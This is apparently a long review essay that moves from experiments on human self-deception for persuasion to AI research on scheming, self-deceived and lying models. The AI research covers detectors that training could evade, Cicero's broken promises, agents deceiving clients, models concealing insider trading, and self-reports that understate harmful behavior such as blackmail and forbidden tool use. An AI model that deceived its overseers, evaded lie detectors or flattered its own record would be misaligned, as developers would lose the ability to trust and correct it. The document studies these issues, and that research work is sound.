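Participants in the Munich experiments had little information they could distort. In *Strategically delusional* (2019, journal version 2020), Soldà, Ke and colleagues let some participants choose what to find out. They gave 600 people a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half then wrote an essay to convince readers that they had done well, and afterward were paid to estimate their own scores accurately. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Nobody knew about the second task while doing the first, so only those who started with the essay had a reason to persuade before they had a reason to be accurate.

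People who wrote the essay before estimating their results thought they had answered 23.2 questions correctly and beaten 73 percent of the other participants. People who made their estimates first thought they had answered 22.5 correctly and beaten 70 percent. Both differences are statistically significant and support the bias link. But both groups had answered almost 24 questions correctly, so the people with a reason to persuade underestimated their scores by 0.6 questions, and the people with a reason to be accurate underestimated theirs by 1.4. Wanting to persuade therefore brought people's beliefs about their own scores closer to the truth. It further inflated only their beliefs about how they compared with others.

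Some participants could choose ten questions and learn whether they had answered them correctly. Those preparing to persuade had answered 80 percent of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67 percent for those preparing to estimate their scores. The persuaders had also answered 80 percent of the whole test correctly, so their feedback was representative and doesn't show that they were looking for good news. The other group had picked unusually hard questions, presumably to check answers they were unsure about.

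Soldà and colleagues repeated this part of the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory. The persuaders did choose flattering feedback, which showed a success rate 12 points higher than on their whole test. They overestimated their scores by 1.3 questions, while the other group underestimated theirs by 1.6. This is closer to what Trivers predicted, but over a third of the difference arose because the persuaders happened to do worse on the test. The two groups' beliefs about their scores differed by 1.7 questions, which was not statistically significant.

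Soldà and colleagues also predicted that the bias would grow when participants had more freedom to choose their information. They compared people who received no feedback, people who saw results for ten preselected questions, and people who chose which ten to see. They found no clear evidence for the prediction.

To test the persuasion link, Soldà and colleagues had five readers judge each essay and guess its writer's score. In the online sample, readers guessed about half a question higher for people who had written the essay first. The difference was no longer significant after subtracting the writers' real scores, and readers did not find these essays more convincing. Among participants who chose their own feedback, believing they had answered one more question correctly raised readers' guesses by an estimated 0.63 questions. This estimate is significant for the laboratory sample and for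 the two samples combined, but not for the online sample alone.

It also depends on the assumption that the order of the tasks affected the essays only by changing the writers' confidence. Soldà and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, and it is doubtful. A writer who had chosen easier questions could truthfully tell readers that she had checked ten answers and found eight correct. One who had first made a sober estimate of her score might put that estimate in her essay. Either could change how readers judged the essay even if the writer's confidence had no effect.

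### Debaters who come to believe their own side

Participants in laboratory experiments are rarely practiced persuaders, and they may behave differently when their reputations are at stake. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) therefore studied debaters at four international competitions in *Self-Persuasion*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2022. Organizers assign debaters at random to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, just before and after the debates.

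For example, one motion regretted the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 percent of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, which would help supporters of the motion if true. They also estimated how likely their side was to win in the other rooms debating the same motion. The researchers left out each debater's own room so that she would not simply be predicting her own success. Accurate answers could win prizes of up to €50. Finally, debaters divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

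After the 15 minutes of preparation, debaters assigned to support a motion rated the facts that favored it as 7.2 points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that supporters would win in other rooms. The two sides' donations hardly differed. Their views did not clearly converge during the hour of debate that followed, although debaters could afterward name more arguments for the other side. In the two online tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs was still 80 percent as large the next day.

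This is some of the best evidence for the bias link. Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about 21 percent of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. That comparison makes the debaters look more resistant than they were, because most of those studies involved lawsuits, wage bargaining or financial advice. The debaters' beliefs changed about as much as in the laboratory studies closest to Trivers's theory. They shifted by 0.26 standard deviations on facts and 0.23 on their side's chances, compared with 0.31 in the Munich experiments, where people had to persuade others of their own ability, and 0.11 in Soldà and colleagues' study. Some of the larger laboratory effects may also be inflated. When other researchers repeated a well-known experiment on bargaining over a fictitious trial, the average effect was about half the original size.

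The debating study also gives a rare measurement of how much money a false belief can cost its holder. At the online tournaments, the same questions were put to adjudicators, who judged the debates and had no side to defend. They had a 69 percent chance of winning the prize for accuracy, while debaters had about 65 percent. That difference was worth 19 cents when the prize was €5 and €2 when it was €50. If people weigh the benefits of self-deception against its drawbacks, they should deceive themselves less when accuracy pays more. The larger prize made no visible difference to factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5, but this could have been chance.

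Debaters with more than the median years of debating experience were about half as biased about the facts as the others, but just as biased about their side's chances. The adjudicators, most of whom know debating well, predicted the bias about chances almost exactly, so people can know about this bias in others even though experience in debating doesn't remove it.

Debaters scored slightly higher when their beliefs matched the side they had to argue. This was also true of beliefs they had stated before learning their side. The organizers assigned sides at random, so differences in ability cannot explain the result for these earlier beliefs. But all the *p*-values were between 0.05 and 0.10, and Schwardmann and colleagues call the evidence only indicative. Debaters who already believed in their side may also have scored higher because they knew more facts that supported it.

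Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalyzed the data with different statistical methods. The bias link held up in every check. For instance, controlling for debaters' beliefs before the assignment reduced the effect on facts only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. They could not rerun the analysis of the scores, because publishing individual scores would have identified the debaters, so outsiders have not checked that finding, which is the weaker of the two.

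Brunetti and colleagues also found an asymmetry that the theory does not predict. Debaters who had to support a motion shifted 9.3 points in its favor from their earlier answers, but those who had to oppose it did not shift against it. Schwardmann and colleagues had instead compared debaters' beliefs with the adjudicators' and concluded that both sides shifted equally. It is therefore unclear whether opponents deceived themselves at all, though the two sides clearly ended up with different beliefs.

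### Persuasion without self-deception

Competitive debaters' beliefs shift toward the side they argue, but it would be odd if Trivers's mechanism were the cause. Everyone in the room knows that the organizers assigned the sides, so a debater who argues for something she doesn't believe is not lying. Adjudicators have no reason to watch for signs of insincerity, and she gains nothing by hiding them. People who often need to seem sincere may deceive themselves out of habit, even when nobody cares whether they are sincere. Or the shift may have nothing to do with seeming sincere.

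The French researcher Hugo Mercier favors an explanation of the latter kind. He and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade others. Someone with a case to make looks mainly for arguments on her own side, and her belief changes as a by-product because she is impressed by how many she finds. In this account, the biased search is useful because it supplies good arguments, but the biased belief need not be useful.

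This account has some support, because before the debate the debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 percent of the debaters' bias about their side's chances, but only 14 percent of their bias about facts. Trivers's mechanism need not explain the rest, since a count of arguments does not measure how strong or memorable each one was. Schwardmann and colleagues say their experiment cannot decide between the two theories.

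Mercier raised two further objections in comments to Scientific American. He calls the idea of self-deception misleading because no part of a person deliberately fools another part that is the "self." This repeats the older dispute about what the word means, and von Hippel and Trivers could accept the point without changing their predictions. His more serious objection is that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, when other people learn the truth.

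The experiments cannot answer this because listeners had no chance to learn the truth and then punish anyone. In Munich, an employer spent a few seconds with each contestant and did not have to work with her afterward. The readers of the essays never met the writers. These studies therefore estimate the gains from successful deception but not the penalty for being exposed. The study of schoolboys is a partial exception, since the boys had two years to see how good their classmates really were at sport, and the overconfident boys still became more popular.

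*Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (Zhang and Rand, 2024) described a way to test the by-product explanation directly. Zhang and Rand wrote that the self-deception account was popular but untested. In their design, some participants earn money for writing messages that persuade others to support or oppose a social issue. Others earn money for summarizing the arguments on one side. Both groups think about one-sided material, but only the first has anyone to convince. If summarizing changes people's beliefs as much as persuading does, a wish to convince others is not needed to explain the change. If persuading changes them more, Trivers's theory has to explain the difference.

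Zhang and Rand's 2025 article is titled *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. That conclusion would weaken the usual interpretation of the debating study and of the essays that Soldà and colleagues collected. In both, people prepared or wrote a one-sided case before stating their beliefs, so thinking about that case could have changed their minds even without a wish to seem sincere.

The Munich experiments are harder to explain this way. Contestants stated their beliefs soon after hearing that they would have to persuade someone, before they had made any case, and each said only one sentence in the interviews that followed. Some may have started rehearsing reasons to think they had done well as soon as they heard about the €15. But these experiments come closest to isolating the wish to persuade, which raised private confidence by 4 to 6 percentage points.

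## 2023 to 2026: The argument is applied to AI training

In 2023, two writers on the risks of AI asked whether Trivers's argument could apply to machines. One of them, Hendrycks (2023), imagines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that engineers can read an AI's beliefs and guarantee that it reports them accurately. They could then ask it whether it is working for the good of humans. Hendrycks thinks this would help but would not be enough, because an AI that believed a dangerous plan was safe would report no danger. He cites Trivers and suggests that AIs could come to look more benevolent than they are while "believing their own illusion."

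AIs could misjudge their plans in either direction, but Hendrycks argues that competition favors those that judge them too favorably, because companies copy the AIs that seem to work well and drop the ones that look dangerous. In a made-up example, 100 AIs each have a dangerous plan, and 95 of them recognize the danger and report it. The engineers stop those 95, and the remaining five all sincerely but wrongly believe their plans are safe. This effect can occur even if no AI has a motive for its mistake, as long as some AIs make the mistake and others are copied from them.

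Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer must understand that it is in training and how the training works, have goals that extend beyond the episode (roughly the period over which training rewards its behavior), and pursue reward as a means to power. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent if developers used the standard methods of the time to train a goal-directed model that understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than humans.

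Carlsmith considers whether a scheming AI has to know what it is plotting, as is usually assumed. A politician may believe he is running for office to serve his country when he actually wants the status, and his sincerity makes him more convincing. AIs may face even closer scrutiny for lies, especially if researchers learn to detect lies from a model's internal activity. Training might then favor models that believe they would never betray humans, even though they would. Carlsmith therefore advises developers to use lie detectors only to test models, not to train them.

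Carlsmith counts a self-deceived model as a schemer only if, at some level, it is still performing well as part of a strategy for getting power, and processes running in it would make it escape or take over at the right time. A model so thoroughly self-deceived that it would no longer notice or use an opportunity is not a schemer. If it would still use one, Carlsmith thinks it makes little difference whether the model is lying or self-deceived, except that some lie detectors might catch only a lying model.

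This definition leaves out a milder case that resembles the job candidate. A model with no goals beyond its current task might sincerely describe itself as careful and then cut corners. It would not be a schemer, but its self-report would mislead anyone who relied on it.

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues also cite Trivers and suggest that self-deception may already have begun to appear in language models. Their evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When (a) had been the right answer to all the earlier multiple-choice questions in a prompt, models produced convoluted arguments for why (a) was right again. These arguments look like rationalization, but they are better evidence that models misreport what influenced them than that they deceive themselves, because the models had no more to gain from choosing (a) than the shoppers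 had from choosing the stockings on the right.

### Four kinds of model that earn the same reward

Suppose that developers want a model that tests its code before calling it finished. During training they often ask, "Do you always test your code?", and judges reward the answer yes. At least four kinds of model would earn full marks:

- **An honest model** tests its code and says so.
- **A lying model** correctly represents that it often skips the tests, and says otherwise because that answer does better.
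- **A self-deceived model** represents itself as one that always tests. When it writes code, a separate part of its computation determines whether it runs the tests, and often it doesn't.
- **A reciting model** has learned which words go down well after such a question. Nothing in it represents whether it tests its code.

Which of the four emerges depends on the other training examples and on what the model is like beforehand. Frank's account would predict the honest model if developers also checked the code. The reciting model resembles Dunning's speaker, who says whatever sounds good without asking whether it is true. It is also easier to produce, because a model that has learned to imitate job applications can give a flattering self-description before anyone rewards it for one.

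Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human viewers approved of what they saw. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball. The system misled the viewers without any explicit awareness of them, so it can hardly have been lying.

Even the self-deceived model on this list may not be deceiving itself. The candidate saw the dates of her late projects and explained them away, but training could write a false self-description directly into a model that has never had evidence about its own conduct. Such a model would be more like someone whose parents always told her she was punctual. To deceive itself as the candidate did, it would also have to treat evidence about itself with bias. For example, it might excuse skipped tests in a transcript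 of its own work but criticize them when the same transcript carried another model's name.

### What could replace tells, penalties and the cost of a false belief

Trivers's theory carries over to AI only if something in training catches lying models more often than self-deceived ones.

Hendrycks supports his argument with signs of lying such as fidgeting and a raised voice. These are weak evidence of lying even in people, and they don't exist in a written answer. If a lying model and a self-deceived model write the same sentence, a judge who reads only that sentence will catch both equally often, so self-deception has no advantage over lying in that case.

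A model might have other tells. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that to the extent interrogation works on people, it works because lying tends to make them stressed. Whether models have a similarly consistent sign is an empirical question. The best candidate in 2025 was the reasoning that models wrote before answering. According to Smith and colleagues, models that deceived strategically generally stated their intention there. A judge who penalized reasoning such as "I skipped the tests, but I will say I ran them" would create real detection pressure. However, a model could escape it by leaving that sentence out, without acquiring a false belief, just as a human liar could become a better actor.

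Lying may also leave traces in a model's internal activity. *Rift* (2026) reports an experiment in which models that knew the answer to a question had to make a user believe something false, using lies they invented themselves. A statistic computed from their internal activity was higher for every lie than for the corresponding truth. It rose further when the researchers told the models to hide the lie, though *Rift* cautions that the longer instructions could also have raised it. Such a trace affects training only if someone uses it to decide what to reward. Carlsmith warns against this practice, and it would create the pressure toward self-deception that is otherwise missing.

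Developers could create some of this pressure even if they used a detector only for testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains 1,000 versions of a model, of which 900 are honest, 90 lie and 10 are self-deceived. Its detector catches 90 percent of the liars and none of the self-deceived. If the company discards every version the detector flags, 9 liars and 10 self-deceived models remain. The test is worth running, because it reduces the share of models that misreport themselves from 10 percent to about 2 percent. But over half of the remaining models that misreport themselves are now self-deceived, and the detector cannot find them. Training a model on the detector's output could be worse. It would keep adjusting a lying model until the detector stopped flagging it, and the result might be a model that believes its own false reports or one that lies without the signs the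 detector picks up.

Penalties also work differently in training. A person caught lying may lose her job or reputation, but when a judge catches a model lying during training, the answer gets a low score and the algorithm makes it less likely. The model loses nothing else unless it has goals beyond the episode. A schemer has such goals, and exposure might lead its developers to change them, so it would have a strong motive to seem sincere. But the training algorithm responds only to scores. Only the schemer's own planning could take the later loss into account, and the schemer would then need some way to change its own beliefs. The severe penalty in Hendrycks's argument comes after training, when a company drops a model.

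A false belief about oneself is harmful when one acts on it. A model that believes it always tests its code might tell a user that no further checks are necessary, or plan a long task without leaving time for mistakes. In a simple conversation, a model may use its self-description only to answer questions about itself, in which case a false belief does almost no harm. Smith and colleagues note that purely conversational models lack a clear distinction between talking and acting, which makes it hard even to establish what they believe.

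Von Hippel and Trivers argue that lying takes people more effort than sincerity, and it might also take a model more computation. Carlsmith mentions a similar disadvantage for schemers, which may perform worse because they have to reason about when to cooperate and when to defect. Training might therefore favor sincerity even if nothing gave lies away. But a model that only recites needs even less computation than a self-deceived one, since it needs no picture of itself.

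*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) claims to have found self-deception in AI agents under competition. The agents bid for contracts from a client that saw only their public statements, not their real abilities. After a session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy in words, while the model's parameters stayed the same. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent after this revision, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64 to 78 percent.

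Ying and colleagues also asked the agents how honest they had been and compared their answers with the verdicts of an auditor, another AI model that knew the true facts. Competition alone led to more deception, but agents that had revised their strategies without guidance admitted all the deception that the auditor found. Only agents that the researchers had steered toward deception admitted less, 67 percent for Gemini and 70 percent for Qwen. Ying and colleagues interpret the missing admissions as self-deception. But an agent whose strategy is to mislead others may also lie about doing so, or may regard an exaggerated sales pitch as fair. The client could not tell lies from sincere mistakes, so Trivers's theory gives no reason to expect self-deception here.

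### A simpler way for words and behavior to come apart

A model's self-description can also diverge from its behavior without any pressure to hide lies. Developers may reward self-descriptions on some examples and task behavior on others, with different judges for each. If nobody compares the two, training can shape each to fit its own judges' preferences.

In an invented example, a model asked how it handles disagreement says either "I would not give in to pushback" or "I might give in." When a user disputes a correct answer, the model either stands by the answer or gives in. Before training, it chooses each option half the time in both situations. The judges of self-descriptions prefer "I would not give in" in 90 percent of comparisons. The task raters cannot easily check the facts, and in 60 percent of comparisons they prefer the response that gives in, which sounds more agreeable.

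Under the scoring formula used in training by reward, an answer preferred 90 percent of the time leads by 2.20 points, and one preferred 60 percent of the time leads by 0.41. A common form of this training also penalizes a model for departing from its earlier behavior, with a penalty of strength β. Fully successful training then multiplies the original odds of the preferred answer by *e*^(lead/β). With β = 0.5 and even original odds, the odds become 81 to 1 for the self-description and 2.25 to 1 for giving in. The trained model says 99 percent of the time that it would not give in, but it gives in 69 percent of the time.

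Nobody in this example tries to catch a lie, and the result would be the same if lies were impossible to detect. The two explanations therefore make different predictions. If the gap comes from Trivers's mechanism, it should grow when developers get better at detecting insincerity. If it comes from separate rewards, better lie detection should make no difference, but rewarding a model when what it says matches what it does should shrink it.

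The example assumes that training can change the model's words without changing its behavior. If a single tendency instead controls both, the model claims to stand firm exactly as often as it does. With equal numbers of task examples and self-descriptions, the two leads average 0.90 in favor of firmness, so the model stands firm, and says it would, 86 percent of the time. In this case, rewarding the display produces the disposition, as in Frank's account. With more than about five task examples for every self-description, the average favors giving in, and the model usually gives in and says that it would.

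Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, because the same parameters contribute to both words and actions without necessarily linking them. The argument also assumes that raters prefer models that give in. Park and colleagues cite early research in which further reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not make models more inclined to agree with users.

An AI trained to say what it expects to do may still act differently later. Meta trained Cicero, an AI that plays the board game *Diplomacy*, to send messages that reflected the moves it expected to make. In one game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Such a promise can be an accurate forecast when Cicero makes it and become false when Cicero plans again. Replanning cannot explain another case that Park and colleagues found, in which Cicero first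 agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then offered to defend England there.

*From Hallucination to Scheming (2026)* uses the term "behavioral deception" for misleading outputs that arise from how training works, not from pursuing a goal that deception serves. The invented model fits this description, but its answers alone don't show whether it has a false belief about itself, no belief, or a true belief that it conceals.

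### What would make a model's self-report sincere

It is easy to understand what it means for a person's self-report to be sincere, but hard to check whether it is. For a language model, it is less clear what a self-report has to match to be sincere.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models lie. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. The researchers wrote 1,500 scenarios that pressure a model to state a falsehood about a checkable fact. They also asked about the same fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the unpressured answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief and counted a statement under pressure that contradicted them as a lie. If the answers disagreed, they recorded that the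 model had no belief and did not count a lie.

This procedure separates honesty from accuracy. A model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure counts as honest but wrong. Ren and colleagues used another model to extract the claims from each answer, and its results agreed with human labeling in 86.4 percent of 150 examples. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 percent of cases. The procedure does not measure intent and relies on scenarios in which an intent to mislead is plausible.

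The test is less useful for statements that a model makes about itself. "What was the US poverty rate in 2020?" is a neutral question, but "Would you give in to pushback?" is not if the model's developers have rewarded one answer to it. The self-deceived model and the reciting model would both give that answer with or without pressure, so both would pass as honest. A lying model would also pass if it told the same lie every time.

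Smith and colleagues raise two further problems. One is that models may treat the scenarios as fiction, and saying something false while acting a part is not lying. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked it what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

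The other problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, a model could sincerely describe itself differently in two conversations, and neither description would necessarily predict what it does.

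Smith and colleagues propose a practical standard by which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. By this standard, a model that believes its own claim that it would not give in should also act as if the claim were true. To test this, a researcher could tell the model that users will dispute its correct answers, then let it choose whether a second model reviews its replies. If its score depends on the final answers, a model that believes it will stand firm has little reason to choose a reviewer, while a lying model has good reason to, unless it expects someone to connect the choice with its earlier claim. The test could mislead if a model that only recites the claim had also learned that confident speakers turn down help, so establishing a belief would take several different choices.

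### When a misleading answer is evidence of a deceptive goal

Smith and colleagues also consider why a model gives a misleading answer, whatever it believes, using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner will believe. A poker player bluffs because she expects it to change what her opponent believes. A reciting model would be like the dog, while a model that lies in the full sense would be like the poker player.

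Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that researchers often infer a bluff from behavior that can occur without one. He imagines a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program says it will trade and will not admit it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the program selects the answer for its effect on the user.

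Shkolnikov tested this argument on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He could measure their preferences between possible answers before they gave one. In one experiment, he told them to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE." Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so the model could not have made a particular choice. When he then asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt specified a secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9 percent.

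The models also gave reasons for choices they had not made until he asked. Like the shoppers with their stockings, they produced an explanation that fitted the choice. This shows that a model can report an earlier mental event that never happened. But some self-reports are about something that exists before anyone asks. A tendency to give in to pushback, for example, is already in a model's parameters, so a statement about that tendency can be right or wrong.

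Another experiment tested for something closer to a bluff. The models played Alpha, an automated trader that had used an inside tip, and were asked whether they had received inside information. The preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when their manager, Amy, did not already know about the tip than when she did. Denial brought no financial advantage, and the difference suggests that the models' answers depended partly on whether the listener could be misled. But the effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. For positively worded questions it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, and for negatively worded ones it was only 8 points and 1 point.

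Shkolnikov then tried to find out where the concealment strategy came from. Some prompts gave the model a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, while others also told it exactly how. Adding these instructions raised the preference for concealment by about another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He concludes that the origin of any strategy not given in the prompt remains unknown, because the model may have learned it from its training text.

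These results come from two mid-sized models playing a fictional trader, so the doubts about role-play apply here too. Shkolnikov also sets a very high standard for calling a deceptive goal a model's own. People get many of their motives from evolution and upbringing, and we still hold them responsible for their lies. But his main point applies to the model that gives in while claiming to stand firm. Its claims can mislead a user even if no process in the model aims to mislead anyone. A researcher can check whether those claims are reliable without settling what goals the model has, by asking it how often it would give in and then counting how often it does.

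## 2024 to 2026: Tests of whether AI models' self-reports predict their behavior

The earliest tests of self-knowledge in language models gave hopeful results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) taught models to predict their own answers through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. A model would see a question and predict, for instance, the second word of its answer. After this training, models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same record of those answers. Binder and colleagues concluded that a model has some access to itself that an outsider lacks. This would meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people, that a self-report be more accurate than an outsider's guess.

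*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out two weaknesses in this evidence. Models showed strong signs of introspection only after fine-tuning, so models without that training may lack the ability. The outsider may also have done worse simply because it was a different model. Models trained on different text favor different answers, which makes each better at predicting its own answers even without introspection.

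Two studies from 2025 examined other kinds of self-knowledge. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, meaning code with flaws an attacker could exploit. The models could then describe the habit ("The code I write is insecure"), although the training examples never described it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models can sometimes detect their own internal states, and that more capable models are better at it.

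A developer who asks a model whether it would give in to pushback wants to know how the model tends to act across many situations, including habits that nobody deliberately trained into it.

### Stated values and actual choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models. They expected a gap between the two because models learn from human text, and people often say one thing and do another.

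*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models can have very consistent stated preferences and still not act on them. Seven models chose between pairs of outcomes in four areas, including animals and public policy. The researchers fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest, with an average accuracy of 94 percent.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment when they answered questions than when they played, so their answers made them look better than their choices did. However, Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in 2026 that stated preferences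 do predict behavior in particular settings.

Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers question the models. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They asked each model which of two values mattered more, and separately had it choose between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas that set values against each other. They then calculated how closely the value rankings from the two methods agreed.

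When models always had to pick a side, the agreement between their answers to abstract questions and their choices in dilemmas varied greatly across models. When they could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose for most models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in one large Llama model. The models gave these noncommittal answers at least 48 percent of the time, so the forced answers had probably included many preferences too weak to affect a choice. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues left undecided answers out of the rankings, which left few choices to rank for many models, so the low correlations don't show that these models act against their values.

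Giving a model its own ranking of values as an instruction before the dilemmas did not reliably make its choices match that ranking better, and the Claude models' choices matched their stated values less well afterward. The dilemmas are also only written scenarios, so a model that picks an action is still saying what it would do. The experiment therefore compares abstract answers with concrete ones, not with behavior.

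These comparisons also lack a baseline. If nearly all AI assistants report that they value truthfulness and nearly all are mostly truthful, one model's stated values will predict most other models' behavior as well as its own. The agreement would then show that the model can describe AI assistants in general, but not that it has any self-knowledge.

### A test with nine behaviors

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, added the missing baseline. They measured how models behaved in nine existing tests and asked the models to predict the results. Four tests use written questions to measure how accurate a model is, how often it gives in to pushback, how often it picks an answer it thinks is wrong because that answer earns more points, and whether its decisions about loans or parole depend on the applicant's demographic group. A fifth uses scenarios from the MASK benchmark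 to measure lying under pressure.

In the other four tests, the model acts as an agent with tools. Blandfort and Pawar counted how often it used a forbidden tool under pressure, broke an airline's rules for a demanding customer, or handed such a customer over to a human. In the last test, the model faces emergencies in which it can resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each leading model was tested both with and without a short period of reasoning before answering, so the study has twelve entries.

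For example, one test measures how often a model gives in to pushback. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on a subject such as law, and whenever it is right, a user insists that a different option is correct. If the model gets 15 questions right and abandons 6 of those answers, its rate for law is 40 percent. Blandfort and Pawar measured this rate in 23 subjects set aside for the final evaluation.

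They then asked the model Llama 3.3 70B, one subject at a time, how many times out of 100 it would change its answer in such situations. It answered zero for every subject. When they showed it the actual questions and the user's objections, its predictions varied and had a correlation of 0.20 with its measured rates. The average rate at which other models changed their answers on each subject predicted Llama's rates better, with a correlation of 0.37.

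The correlation measures whether a model can predict in which situations it is more likely to misbehave, such as in law more than in physics. A model that predicts the same rate for every situation scores zero. Rates based on 20 questions depend partly on chance, so even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest attainable correlation for each model on each test, and excluded cases in which the rates were too noisy or did not vary. They chose their prompts using part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then evaluated the rest once.

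### Asking about AI in general works just as well

In the most important control, the question is how often "capable AI agents in general" would do something, instead of how often "you" would. If a model has knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than its answers about AI agents in general. Another control predicts each model's behavior from the average of the other models' self-reports. The table gives the average correlations with the models' measured behavior.

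| What the models saw | Answers about themselves | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models had only a description, their self-reports predicted almost none of the variation in their behavior. Their predictions improved when they saw the exact items, but were no better when the question was about themselves than when it was about AI in general. The difference between those two results, 0.24 and 0.28, is well within the margin of error.

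The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers makes self-prediction look somewhat worse than it is. It comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels out some of their random errors, while self-prediction uses only one model's answers. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared single models with single models. When models were shown the exact items, a model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with another model's. This fairer comparison still shows almost no advantage for self-prediction.

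Self-knowledge could improve a model's predictions only where models differ from one another. Let *r* be the correlation between one model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* the highest correlation possible given the noise. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is 1 − (*r*/*c*)². If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, for example, the share is 56 percent. The measured share was only about 4 percent for accuracy, because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, but about 97 percent on the agent test where models differed most. The accuracy results are therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. Self-knowledge could have helped much more on the agent tests, but even their "exact items" showed only how the task began, and a model may fail to predict how a long interaction will develop for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge.

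Blandfort and Pawar also gave models a record of their own past rates. This raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, reached 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read one another's. The models predicted no better from their own records than from other models' records.

After Blandfort and Pawar statistically removed what the other models' average behavior could predict, self-predictions based on the exact items still correlated weakly with behavior (0.12). Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and of giving in. It could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the model may have happened to read the items differently from the other models.

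### The self-flattering bias

On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behavior, models' predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 19). When the models saw the exact test items, the difference was 9 points. For accuracy, where a high rate is good, self-predictions based on a description were 7 points higher, so the models were not just giving lower numbers whenever a question was about them.

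Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons they had planned. It also depends a good deal on one test, which involved choosing wrong answers to earn points. The gap was 32 points on that test and averaged about 11 on the other five.

A model's self-report can understate its harmful behavior and still be more accurate than its answer about AI in general. On the points test, models' self-reports were only 2 points too low, while their answers about AI in general were 31 points too high. On the other five tests of harmful behavior, self-reports were too low by 8 to 42 points. Across all nine tests, the average size of the error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for answers about AI in general. Asking about "AI agents" instead of "you" therefore removes much of the understatement, but the resulting estimates are about as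 far from the actual rates.

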